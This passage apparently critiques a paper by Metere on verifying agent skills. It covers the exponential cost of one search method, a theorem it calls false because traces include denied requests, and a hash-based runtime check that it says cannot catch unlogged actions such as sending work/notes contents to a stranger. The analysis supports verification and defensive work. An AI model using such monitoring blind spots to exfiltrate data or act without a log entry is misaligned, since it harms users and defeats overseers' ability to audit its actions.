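For method C, the number of possible sequences of length K is (|D| + 1)^K. The skill in the worked example has three capabilities after a correction (|D| = 3), which gives 65,536 sequences for eight requests but about 10⁶⁰ for 100. Metere describes enumeration as practical only up to eight requests, so the implemented program could not reproduce the example's search. Even with a faster solver, the proposed search could not detect a runtime that fails to record an action, because its encoding defines the log as containing every request and verdict.

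Metere combines the methods in a theorem that every capability in a session's trace belongs to D. As stated, the theorem is false, because the definition of a trace includes requests that the runtime denied. A model would therefore violate the property just by requesting an undeclared capability. Restricting the definition to effects that occur would correct this and match what the other two methods try to establish.

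When a session is too long for the search, Metere relies on a runtime check that compares actual changes with the log. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* uses a similar comparison to decide whether a skill reaches the TESTED level. The test records a hash of every file, lets several hostile agents propose destructive actions, and then compares the changed files with the log. This can expose an unlogged deletion, but only after the fact. Sending the contents of `work/notes` to a stranger changes none of the files, so the hashes would not reveal it.
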